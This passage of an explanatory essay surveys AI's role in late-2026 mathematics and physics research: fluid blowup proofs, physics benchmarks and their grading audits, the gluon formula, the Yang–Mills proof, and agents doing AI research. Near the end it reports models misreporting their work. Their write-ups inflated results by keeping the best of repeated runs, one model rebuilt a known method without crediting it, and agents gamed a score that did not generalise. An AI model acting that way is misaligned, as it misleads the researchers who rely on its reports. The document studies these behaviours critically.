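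OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It points out that it gave different groups every version of the problem, and that two of the four official versions allow a force. It acknowledges that the pair were first on forced Euler. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

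Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem with a totally different method from the pair's. Scientific American adds that the model's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. The papers make this comparison less clear-cut, because the Euler proof is the one that builds a cascade of layers, while the Navier–Stokes proof starts from one collapsing vortex.

The dispute matters a great deal for credit and for whether researchers can trust AI companies with unpublished work, but less for whether models can do research mathematics. In September, the pair had only an unverified proof for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations, so their drafts could not have contained the whole solution. Language models had also generated much of the pair's own Euler proof.

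### A blowup with no outside force

OpenAI's proof left versions A and B open because it did not settle whether a fluid with no external force acting on it always stays smooth. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that such a fluid can lose its smoothness. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's.

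Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the pair used AI heavily and followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. They first had a computer build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales. Suppose each repetition halves the size of the pattern and doubles its speed. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, each repetition then takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first takes one second, the speed doubles infinitely many times in 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. Because the pattern repeats, the computer only has to find one cycle of it.

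An approximate solution is not a proof, so the second step is to show that an exact solution lies close to it. The square root of 2 is a simpler example. Since 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, some number between them has a square of exactly 2, even though no computer can write out all its digits. For a fluid, the proof has to control an entire flow instead of one number, and it must put a guaranteed limit on every rounding error. The 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and has a Lean version.

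Buckmaster already specialised in this approach. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the abstract of Buckmaster's July talk on turning precise numerical solutions into proofs of blowup. In September, Tao (2026) called the numerical approach the more "mainstream" one. He was discussing another team's promising candidate for an Euler blowup, and warned that proving it might still require enormous effort. The Navier–Stokes proof by this approach came ten weeks later.

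The numerical approach also makes feedback easier to get, because a computer can measure how far a candidate flow is from satisfying the equations. Problems that suit AlphaEvolve have the same advantage.

On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released their own proof of an Euler blowup without a force. OpenAI's agents had already found a proof in September, and *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) adapts the method of that earlier proof to the equations for fluid moving through a porous material such as sand.

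The two Navier–Stokes searches narrowed the possibilities differently. OpenAI's researchers spread thousands of agents across all versions of the problem and moved them towards whatever worked. Alpöge and Buckmaster followed a strategy that specialists had been developing since 2013, and used models for much of the work within it.

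## Theoretical physics, from calculation to experiment

The Navier–Stokes equations come from physics, but the proof that they can blow up is mathematics, and it doesn't change how engineers expect water to behave. Some theoretical physicists calculate what an accepted theory predicts, and some derive new results about the theory itself. Others propose new theories of nature, or decide which simplified picture of a messy system is good enough to use. By December 2026, calculation was within reach of language models, and they had also contributed to new results about existing theories.

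### Fifty unpublished calculations

In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (February 2025) tested the models of the time on 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level. The models solved few of the research-level problems.

Twenty months later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested newer models on research-level problems only. They asked specialists for problems with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The specialists supplied 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert would typically need a day or less to solve one, and an expert in a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. Some problems came from unpublished research notes. More often, the contributor changed something in a published calculation so that the old answer no longer applied.

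One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in a spacetime of four dimensions. It asks for the Page time, which is roughly when information starts to escape. A solver would be expected to go through these steps:

1. Find a paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rework its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve them numerically. The equations break down at both ends of the range, so the solver needs a separate approximation there. The solver then adjusts a starting value until the solution meets the conditions at both ends.
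4. Use the solution to find the Page time.

Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru who coordinated the project, had co-written the earlier paper. Adapting it took him about a day.

Each agent got one attempt per problem, with no hints. Agents could run code in both tests and search the web in one of them. The researchers graded only the final answers, which they had converted to numbers where necessary. The costs and token counts below come from the test with web search.

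| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem | Tokens written per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 | 194,000 |

GPT-6 Astra wrote the least text, and its correct answers cost $2.37 each. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much and solved little more than half of the problems. On these problems, choosing good steps mattered far more than searching for longer. The weaker agents often failed at a step an expert would have got right. On the black-string problem, for example, Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

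Taking away web search made little difference, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues concluded that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. The popular claim is therefore right that models rely on memory, but here memory supplied the formulas and not the answers. (Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so the researchers couldn't entirely rule out contamination.)

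At first Astra seemed to have solved only about 90% of the problems. According to Understanding AI, the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, but it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions. The experts corrected their work, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but not lower it. But if an expert and a model independently reach the same hard-to-guess number, it is probably correct, so the answers that already matched needed less checking.

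All the agents failed on one problem. Unlike the rest, it gave a curve and asked the solver to work backwards to a differential equation that would produce it. Whoever set the problem already knew the equation. The intended solution also stretched the wording of the question, so this failure doesn't prove much. Still, Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers face something similar when they have imprecise data and want to know the physics behind it.

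### Twelve real errors in 250 rejected answers

Models looked much worse on another test, CritPt, introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Its 70 challenges took experts an average of more than 40 hours each to create. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on it in 2026, although physicists who used such models found them very capable.

To investigate this mismatch, a Yale-led team had physicists audit CritPt and five other benchmarks (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). For four of the other five, the physicists reviewed 250 questions on which the original grading had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The table shows what they thought was at fault.

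| Benchmark | Question or official answer | Grading | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The grading software marked some correct answers wrong. The model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got no credit because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but didn't give the electron's speed or the distance. The model replied that the time couldn't be determined, and the software marked this wrong because the official answer was 33 nanoseconds.

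The figure of 12 is uncertain. Two reviewers checked 196 of the answers and disagreed on 56, and in 22 of those cases one reviewer blamed the model. Even if all 22 were counted against it, the model would be at fault in at most 34 of 250 cases. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

The corrected scores are harder to interpret than the error counts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The auditors reviewed only questions the model had failed in a separate run, and removed 86 of them as flawed. Removing 86 failures from 202 questions can raise a score of 47% to as much as 82% with no additional correct answers. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but any flawed questions that the model was marked correct on remained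 in the set.

The original CritPt score of 32.3% covers all 70 challenges, while the corrected score of 87.5% covers 54, because the team had experts available for only 56 and dropped two that they couldn't repair. They also reworded 19 challenges and wrote their own reference answers, since the official ones are secret. Nobody has measured a corrected score for the full set.

The model scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges before the team reworded any of them. If it had failed all of the other 14, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, twice the original figure. The choice of challenges therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the rest must come from other differences, such as the grading, the reference answers or the tools available to the model. Auditors were allowed to use AI tools while working out the reference answers, which might have made those answers more likely to agree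 with the model's. But Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

These are all questions with known answers, and models do much worse on open ones. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved an average of 14%. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents didn't fully solve any of them, and made considerably less progress than similar systems had made in mathematics.

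### A formula for gluons

By February 2026, models had nevertheless helped produce a new theoretical result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict how likely a collision is to turn one set of gluons into another by calculating a scattering amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability. The standard method adds a term for every possible sequence of events, and the number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. Yet the total is often very simple. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-term formula for a family of amplitudes.

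A gluon can spin in one of two senses relative to its motion, called plus and minus. Parke and Taylor's formula covers collisions with two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. If there is only one minus gluon, a textbook argument shows that the amplitude is zero, at least in the simplest level of approximation, known as tree level. The argument goes as follows:

- An amplitude for n gluons contains n arrows, one for each gluon's polarisation. Every term multiplies each arrow either by another arrow or by a momentum.
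- Physicists can choose a reference direction freely. If they choose the direction of the minus gluon, all the arrows are at right angles to one another, so the product of any two is zero.
- Every arrow therefore needs a momentum as its partner. But each term contains at most n − 2 momenta, so at least two arrows are left over and the term is zero.

In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that this argument has a gap. Choosing that reference direction involves dividing by a quantity that is zero when the gluons line up in a certain way, called half-collinear. This alignment is possible with complex-valued momenta or in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space, but not with real momenta in ordinary spacetime.

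The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression already has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro, a public model, then simplified these expressions for the special case in which one minus gluon decays into plus gluons. It noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons n:

> amplitude = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of (s_m + t_m)/2

Here s_m and t_m are each +1 or −1, depending on the gluons' momenta. Each factor is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole amplitude (leaving out some standard factors). For six gluons, four short factors replace the 32 terms.

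A pattern that holds for up to six gluons could still fail at seven. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal system based on GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. OpenAI called this a "formal proof" but, as Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, hadn't explained what that meant or whether the proof was in Lean. The physicists checked the formula by hand, using a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

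This problem suited a model because the physicists had supplied worked cases and the answer was short and could be tested reliably. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who first came across these processes about 15 years earlier, said that finding simple formulas had always been fiddly and that he had long thought computers might automate it. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), an assessment by the rival company Anthropic, called the result genuinely new but questioned how far the method would generalise. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) soon extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

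The textbook result still holds for almost all momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) rederives it and treats the half-collinear alignment as an exception. No particle collider can create that alignment, so the formula adds to physicists' knowledge of gluon theory but predicts nothing they could measure.

### Proving that a trusted theory exists

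The theory of gluons is a Yang–Mills theory. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced this type of theory, which generalises electromagnetism, in 1954. Photons, which carry the electromagnetic force, don't act directly on one another, but the carriers of a Yang–Mills force do, as 최 explains in *양-밀스 방정식이 뭐기에?* This makes the equations much harder to handle. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of subatomic particles, is built on theories of this kind. No experiment has seriously challenged it in half a century, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026).

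The Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem has two parts (Douglas 2004, *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*). A solver must prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime and that it has a mass gap. If spacetime is replaced with a grid of points in a finite box, the theory is well defined and computers can calculate with it. Proving that the theory exists means showing that the answers converge as the grid becomes infinitely fine and the box infinitely large, and that the result still obeys the rules of a quantum field theory. Physicists and mathematicians have no agreed list of those rules, as Woit noted in *Formalization of QFT?*, so what a formal proof means depends on which list it uses.

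In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, later at Rutgers University, developed techniques for controlling the theory as the grid becomes finer. OpenAI's proof builds on them, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem with Arthur Jaffe, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. The main difficulty was therefore the enormous amount of careful work needed to carry out a known approach. According to the popular claim, a model should lose track during work like this.

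OpenAI's model completed a written proof on September 9, 2026, and the Lean version was ready on October 16, according to the announcement that Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The Lean version is about a million lines long and took up to 37 days, compared with 17 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof.

The Nobel laureate physicist David Gross led the outside committee, whose other members were Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On November 10 they accepted the result after checking that the Lean code proved the right statement. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The committee kept the written proof private until about a month after the announcement, when it released it following criticism of the secrecy.

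This was a major result in mathematics, but physicists learned nothing new about nature from it. They were already using the theory to make accurate predictions, and the proof didn't change those predictions. If someone had proved that the theory doesn't exist in the mathematicians' sense, the measurements would still have agreed with it, and physicists would probably have treated it as an approximation to some deeper theory. Witten called the proof a very important milestone but thought it was unlikely to change how physicists work.

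The mass gap interests physicists more. It means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, even though the equations start with massless force carriers. A proof might help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. Computer calculations strongly support the existence of a gap, but as of late November 2026 nobody had proved it. Witten guessed that a proof was "pretty far off", because there is no equivalent of Balaban's work to build on. The mass gap is therefore a good future test of whether language models can do more than complete other people's research programmes.

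### Judgement and experiment

A physicist building a model of nature has to decide what to leave out. The schoolbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes small swings. If the pendulum swings 90 degrees to each side, the formula gives a period about 15% too short. A physicist can calculate the exact period and see this error. In research, physicists often approximate because they can't calculate the exact answer, so they have to judge whether the effects they neglected are small enough.

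The Yale-led audit includes a simple example of a model getting this kind of judgement wrong. The question asks where the pieces of a projectile land after it explodes in flight. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used the principle that the pieces' centre of mass keeps following the original path, without checking whether it applied. The principle holds while all the pieces are in the air, but they can land at different times, so their landing places needn't average out to the point where the whole projectile would have landed. An examiner can spot this mistake immediately, but it might go unnoticed for years in a new area of physics.

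Different theories can also fit the same data. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. The cause may be unseen matter, or gravity may depart from Newton's law when it is very weak. Either idea can reproduce the speeds measured in many galaxies, so more accurate calculations of those speeds won't show which is right. Most physicists favour unseen matter because it also explains other observations, such as the pattern in the radiation left over from the early universe.

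A theory can be elegant and mathematically consistent and still be wrong. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that unites three of the four known forces using a symmetry called SU(5). It predicts that protons very rarely decay. In the 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water for such decays and didn't see any, which ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

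OpenAI's October announcement included a theory with the same symmetry that the company called a "unified completion" of the Standard Model. Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their masses, and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. He is a harsh critic of the whole release, but this objection is specific, and a Lean proof can't settle objections of this kind.

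Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, similarly distinguished Yang–Mills from quantum gravity in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. For Yang–Mills, he said, the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. None of this is true of quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, where researchers first have to choose the right physical principles. His colleague Kevin Goldstein thought the biggest obstacle was experimental, because the relevant energies are so hard to reach.

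Experiments can take decades to confirm a theory. Physicists proposed the Higgs field in 1964 and found its particle in 2012. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is to some extent "AI-proof" because it depends on experiment. But human theorists have to wait for the same experiments. The delay limits how quickly anyone can learn which theory is right, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't propose the right one.

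The best evidence that a model can build theories would be a prediction of its own that an experiment later confirmed. The gluon formula and the Yang–Mills proof don't make testable predictions, and the TheoPhysEval problems only require working out what existing theories imply. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

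### What physicists use models for

Even so, many physicists had changed how they work. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin told Understanding AI that he keeps agents running almost 24 hours a day. He had written one of the faulty solutions in TheoPhysEval, and now gives Astra one of his old papers each day to check for mistakes. It nearly always flags something. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 sessions running on his computer during an interview, each with 10 to 20 agents, for a total of 200 to 400. Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known theorists, uses models for some calculations and to search the literature.

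Daniel Harlow of MIT gets much less out of language models. In his area, he said, "the vast majority of the work is figuring out what to do", and by the time he has something to calculate he is about 95% finished. He mainly uses the models to learn about other areas of physics.

These accounts are compatible. A model that calculates instantly saves only 5% of the time on a project that is 5% calculation, but it makes a project that is 80% calculation five times as fast. Karch and Schwartz may also be unusually enthusiastic users, since OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription and Anthropic has given Schwartz free tokens.

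The number of papers suggests that the change extends well beyond a few enthusiasts. From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30% more high-energy theory papers than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Schwartz thought that many of the new papers were badly written but that the science was probably solid, though nobody has time to read them all.

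Harlow's estimate may also understate the effect of easier calculation, because it covers only projects he chose to pursue. Maldacena said physicists now find AI helpful for calculations that used to be too long, so some projects that weren't worth starting before may be now.

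## Choosing questions and inventing concepts

Mathematicians had already posed the question of whether a fluid can blow up before OpenAI's agents worked on it. The fifth premise is about research where nobody has posed the question yet. A proof search in Lean starts from a statement that defines what counts as finished. Without one, a solver has to choose a question, put it in an answerable form, invent concepts if the existing ones don't fit, and decide whether the answer matters. The MIT physicist Daniel Harlow regards figuring out what to do as nearly all of his work.

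The history of the prime numbers has examples of three different kinds of research:

- **Conjecture making** is proposing a statement that may be true. As a teenager in the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and guessed that about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime, where ln n is the natural logarithm of n. Near a million, that is about one number in 14.
- **Theory building** is creating concepts that make new questions possible. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended Euler's infinite sum to complex numbers, and showed that the zeros of the resulting function control how the primes are spread out.
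- **Problem solving** is answering a question that somebody has already stated. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently used Riemann's function to prove Gauss's guess.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, so nobody could have asked it before Riemann built the theory. The proof that Alpöge made with Claude in November 2026 was exceptional problem solving, but it answered a question Riemann had posed 167 years earlier.

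Lauren Williams of Harvard, a co-founder of First Proof, described research to The Indian Express as finding a big question, developing a framework that divides it into smaller ones, and answering those. First Proof tests only the answers to small questions, because they are the easiest part to measure. Her colleague Mohammed Abouzaid said mathematicians tend to judge a result by the new questions it raises. They can be disappointed when a conjecture is resolved in a way that leaves nothing more to investigate. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't measure this, since a proof of either outcome would be equally valid.

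### Programs that make conjectures

Computers have been making conjectures since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician started with elementary concepts, modified and combined them, and looked for patterns in examples. It arrived at the definition of a prime number, and at the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Mathematicians had known both for centuries. The program didn't try to prove its conjectures, and it chose which to pursue using principles Lenat had supplied.

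Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, combined conjecturing with proof. Their system, Minimo, learned from the axioms of a subject alone, with no human theorems or proofs. It used a small language model that began with random weights, and it repeated four steps:

1. The model writes conjectures. At each token, software allows only the choices that keep the statement meaningful, so even an untrained model writes well-formed mathematics.
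2. The same model guides a search for proofs in Peano, the proof language with a finite choice of steps.
3. When the search finds a proof, the software measures how improbable the model considered it. A proof that the model thought very unlikely counts as hard.
4. The model trains on the proofs and on the conjectures, each labelled with its difficulty. The software can then request harder conjectures.

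The target keeps changing, because a conjecture that is hard today becomes easy once the model has learned from its proof. Minimo also uses failed proof searches. For example, if a search fails to prove that a + b = b + a but proves along the way that a + 0 = a, the software relabels the attempt as a successful proof of a + 0 = a. Poesia and colleagues got hundreds of new true conjectures this way. The system improved in logic, arithmetic and group theory, including on textbook theorems it had not trained on.

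Minimo partly answers the complaint that a prover, unlike a Go program, has no opponent. But "provable and hard" is a poor definition of a good question. For example, hardly anyone would care whether a particular 200-digit number has exactly three prime factors, even though proving it may be very hard.

Later work has mostly kept the same goal. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma of Stanford ran a similar loop in Lean with a language model already trained on a lot of mathematics. The model proved about twice as many statements from a large practice set as earlier systems trained by expert iteration. AlphaProof's variants of a hard problem are also conjectures, but they are meant to help solve a problem that somebody else chose.

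Models can also make conjectures that people want. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the formula for the gluon amplitudes from a few worked cases, much as Gauss guessed the density of primes from his tables. But the physicists had already decided that these amplitudes were worth calculating, which was a large part of finding the question.

### Could a model have invented general relativity?

Zahavy argues that language models can't take the step that general relativity required. His argument has six parts:

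1. Models learn by reducing prediction errors, which makes them good at induction, or finding general patterns in data.
2. Newton's theory of gravity left almost no error to reduce, so induction could not have led to a replacement.
3. Deduction could not have done so either. It derives consequences from axioms, and Einstein needed new axioms.
4. Einstein must therefore have used a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. He did this by imagining a physical experience.
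5. A language model has only text, with no physical experience behind the words.
6. So a language model can't make the jump from experience to new axioms.

The experience in the fourth part is that of a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor moves up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. This equivalence principle has consequences that nobody had observed. A beam of light crossing the box would seem to curve downwards, because the box speeds up while the light is on its way, so gravity must bend light too. In a box three metres wide, accelerating at the rate at which objects fall on Earth, the beam would drop by about a third of the width of a proton, which no existing measurement would have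 hinted at.

The one known anomaly in Newton's theory was a shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century. Zahavy says it didn't prompt Einstein's work. But it helped Einstein choose between theories. By the summer of 1915, he knew that his 1913 draft theory got Mercury's orbit wrong. On November 18, he announced that his new equations gave the right orbit, and he completed the theory a week later. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that the equations gave the right number without being adjusted to fit it. A system that proposed many theories could have used the same anomaly to reject most of them.

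The first part of the argument also conflates how a model is trained with what it can do afterwards. Training adjusts a model to predict text more accurately or earn more reward on practice problems. But a trained model working on gravity doesn't need an error in the astronomical data to get started. It could look for contradictions between theories, such as the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and electromagnetic effects, which travel at the speed of light. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly notice such a conflict, but thinks finding a contradiction is very different from finding the axioms that resolve it.

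A model might find the axioms by searching over principles. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein combined, which have only 128 possible subsets. He says that current systems could in theory remove a mistaken assumption by trying different subsets, which took Einstein two years. But such a search can't add a principle that isn't on the list.

The existing data contained a clue to the equivalence principle, though it was a coincidence rather than an error. In Newton's theory, one kind of mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, and another determines how hard the object is to accelerate. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to within about one part in a billion, but the theory didn't explain why. A model that searched textbooks for unexplained coincidences might well have found this one, but it would still have had to think of treating the two kinds of mass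 as the same thing.

The evidence that this thought requires a body is mainly Einstein's own account of how he thought, which shows one way to reach the principle but not that it is the only way. Physicists now teach the accelerating box in words and equations, but a model that explains it today was trained on thousands of descriptions of it, so the explanation is not evidence that the model could have invented the thought experiment.

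Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He suggests that the equivalent of physical experience in mathematics would be an abstract landscape of formal systems. The new results in pure mathematics therefore don't directly refute his proposal.

### Forgetting an algorithm and reinventing it

The obvious experiment is to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it proposes the equivalence principle. An easier approach is to make an existing model forget something and ask the model to rediscover it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* did this with 20 famous algorithms, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, including Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others and Dijkstra's for finding the shortest route through a network.

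The researchers adjusted three openly available models so that they no longer reproduced a given algorithm, then set them a programming task that needed it. The models could write, run and correct code. Between them, they recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. This doesn't prove that they invented those algorithms, because the adjustment may not have fully removed them. With general hints about the approach, the models recovered some of the algorithms they had missed.

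Another test examined whether models can detect that the theory they have been given is wrong. As Clark describes it, an agent receives a sample of unknown material and a program that simulates heat flowing through it, and can run a few experiments. In some versions, the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample or heat escaping through its sides. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable in those versions at their default settings.

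The best models can therefore doubt a framework when measurements contradict it. But here there is an error to detect, and the possible causes are all familiar to physicists. The Decoder's summary of Zahavy's paper compares this kind of reasoning to a doctor matching symptoms to known diseases. Zahavy agrees that models can reason this way, but doubts that they can think of a cause that no one has described yet.

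### A new idea or a new concept

Hairer said in February 2026 that he had yet to see a model produce a "genuinely new idea and/or concept". He was replying to a high-school student who worried that AI would make mathematicians useless, according to The Indian Express.

Having a new idea is a different standard from inventing a new concept, because an idea may be a way to approach a single problem. Plausible examples of new ideas existed by October. One is the main idea of the unit-distance proof, though specialists could trace most of its ingredients to earlier work. The Unique Games proof is a better candidate, because Moshkovitz thought its construction was completely new.

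A concept has to be useful beyond the proof that introduced it. Number theorists have used Dirichlet's characters for many purposes besides the theorem he invented them for. The construction in the Unique Games proof may also find other uses, but after two months it is too soon to tell. It was also devised to reach a goal that Khot had set in 2002. The shared geometric framework behind many of the results of November 2026 is another possibility, since it has already been used on several problems.

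By early December, nobody had shown that a model had introduced a concept that mathematicians then adopted for their own questions. This is weak evidence that models can't, because mathematicians would not have had time to adopt a concept that a person introduced that autumn either.

### Agents with an open question

Several groups have tested parts of open-ended research directly, mostly in AI research, where an agent can run its own experiments on a computer.

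*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure invention. The researchers asked two models to devise a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and an existing method to improve on, but no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method humans had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

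On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding improvements that broke the rules of the task. Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their own reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. Even if a method does nothing and its scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score.

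Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye concluded that models still had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. So the first two models' low scores can't be due only to a lack of invention.

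The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well. Many human projects with the same budget produce no improvement, and nobody tested how often a group of researchers given the task would match the published result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents were given a research question instead of a score to beat. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and each was the central question of its paper. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for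 experiments. The researchers who wrote the human papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

They rejected both papers, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents read the literature competently, and both sets of authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems by themselves. But they gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, though it had about 110 hours left.

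The agents narrowed their choices too quickly, on poor evidence, and then stayed with the options that remained. This is nearly the opposite of what the popular claim predicts, which is that they would get lost because research offers too many possible steps for a model to handle.

The agents could have their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, and the reviewer in their own set-up never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the same complaints as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims when they needed to rethink the project. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on different software failed in similar ways, although it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The Claude agents left more than half of theirs unspent.

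The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Their collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had settled on a conclusion too early. People supplied the questions, so the study tested how well agents pursue a given question and not their ability to choose one.

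### The same kind of work with a fixed score

Agents do far better in AI research when a single number measures success. In an Anthropic experiment, the task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

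The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method then gave no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models. The agents had tended to exploit peculiarities of the small models and data in the experiment. A researcher who cared about the underlying question would have wanted a method that also worked on other models and data, but the score didn't measure that.

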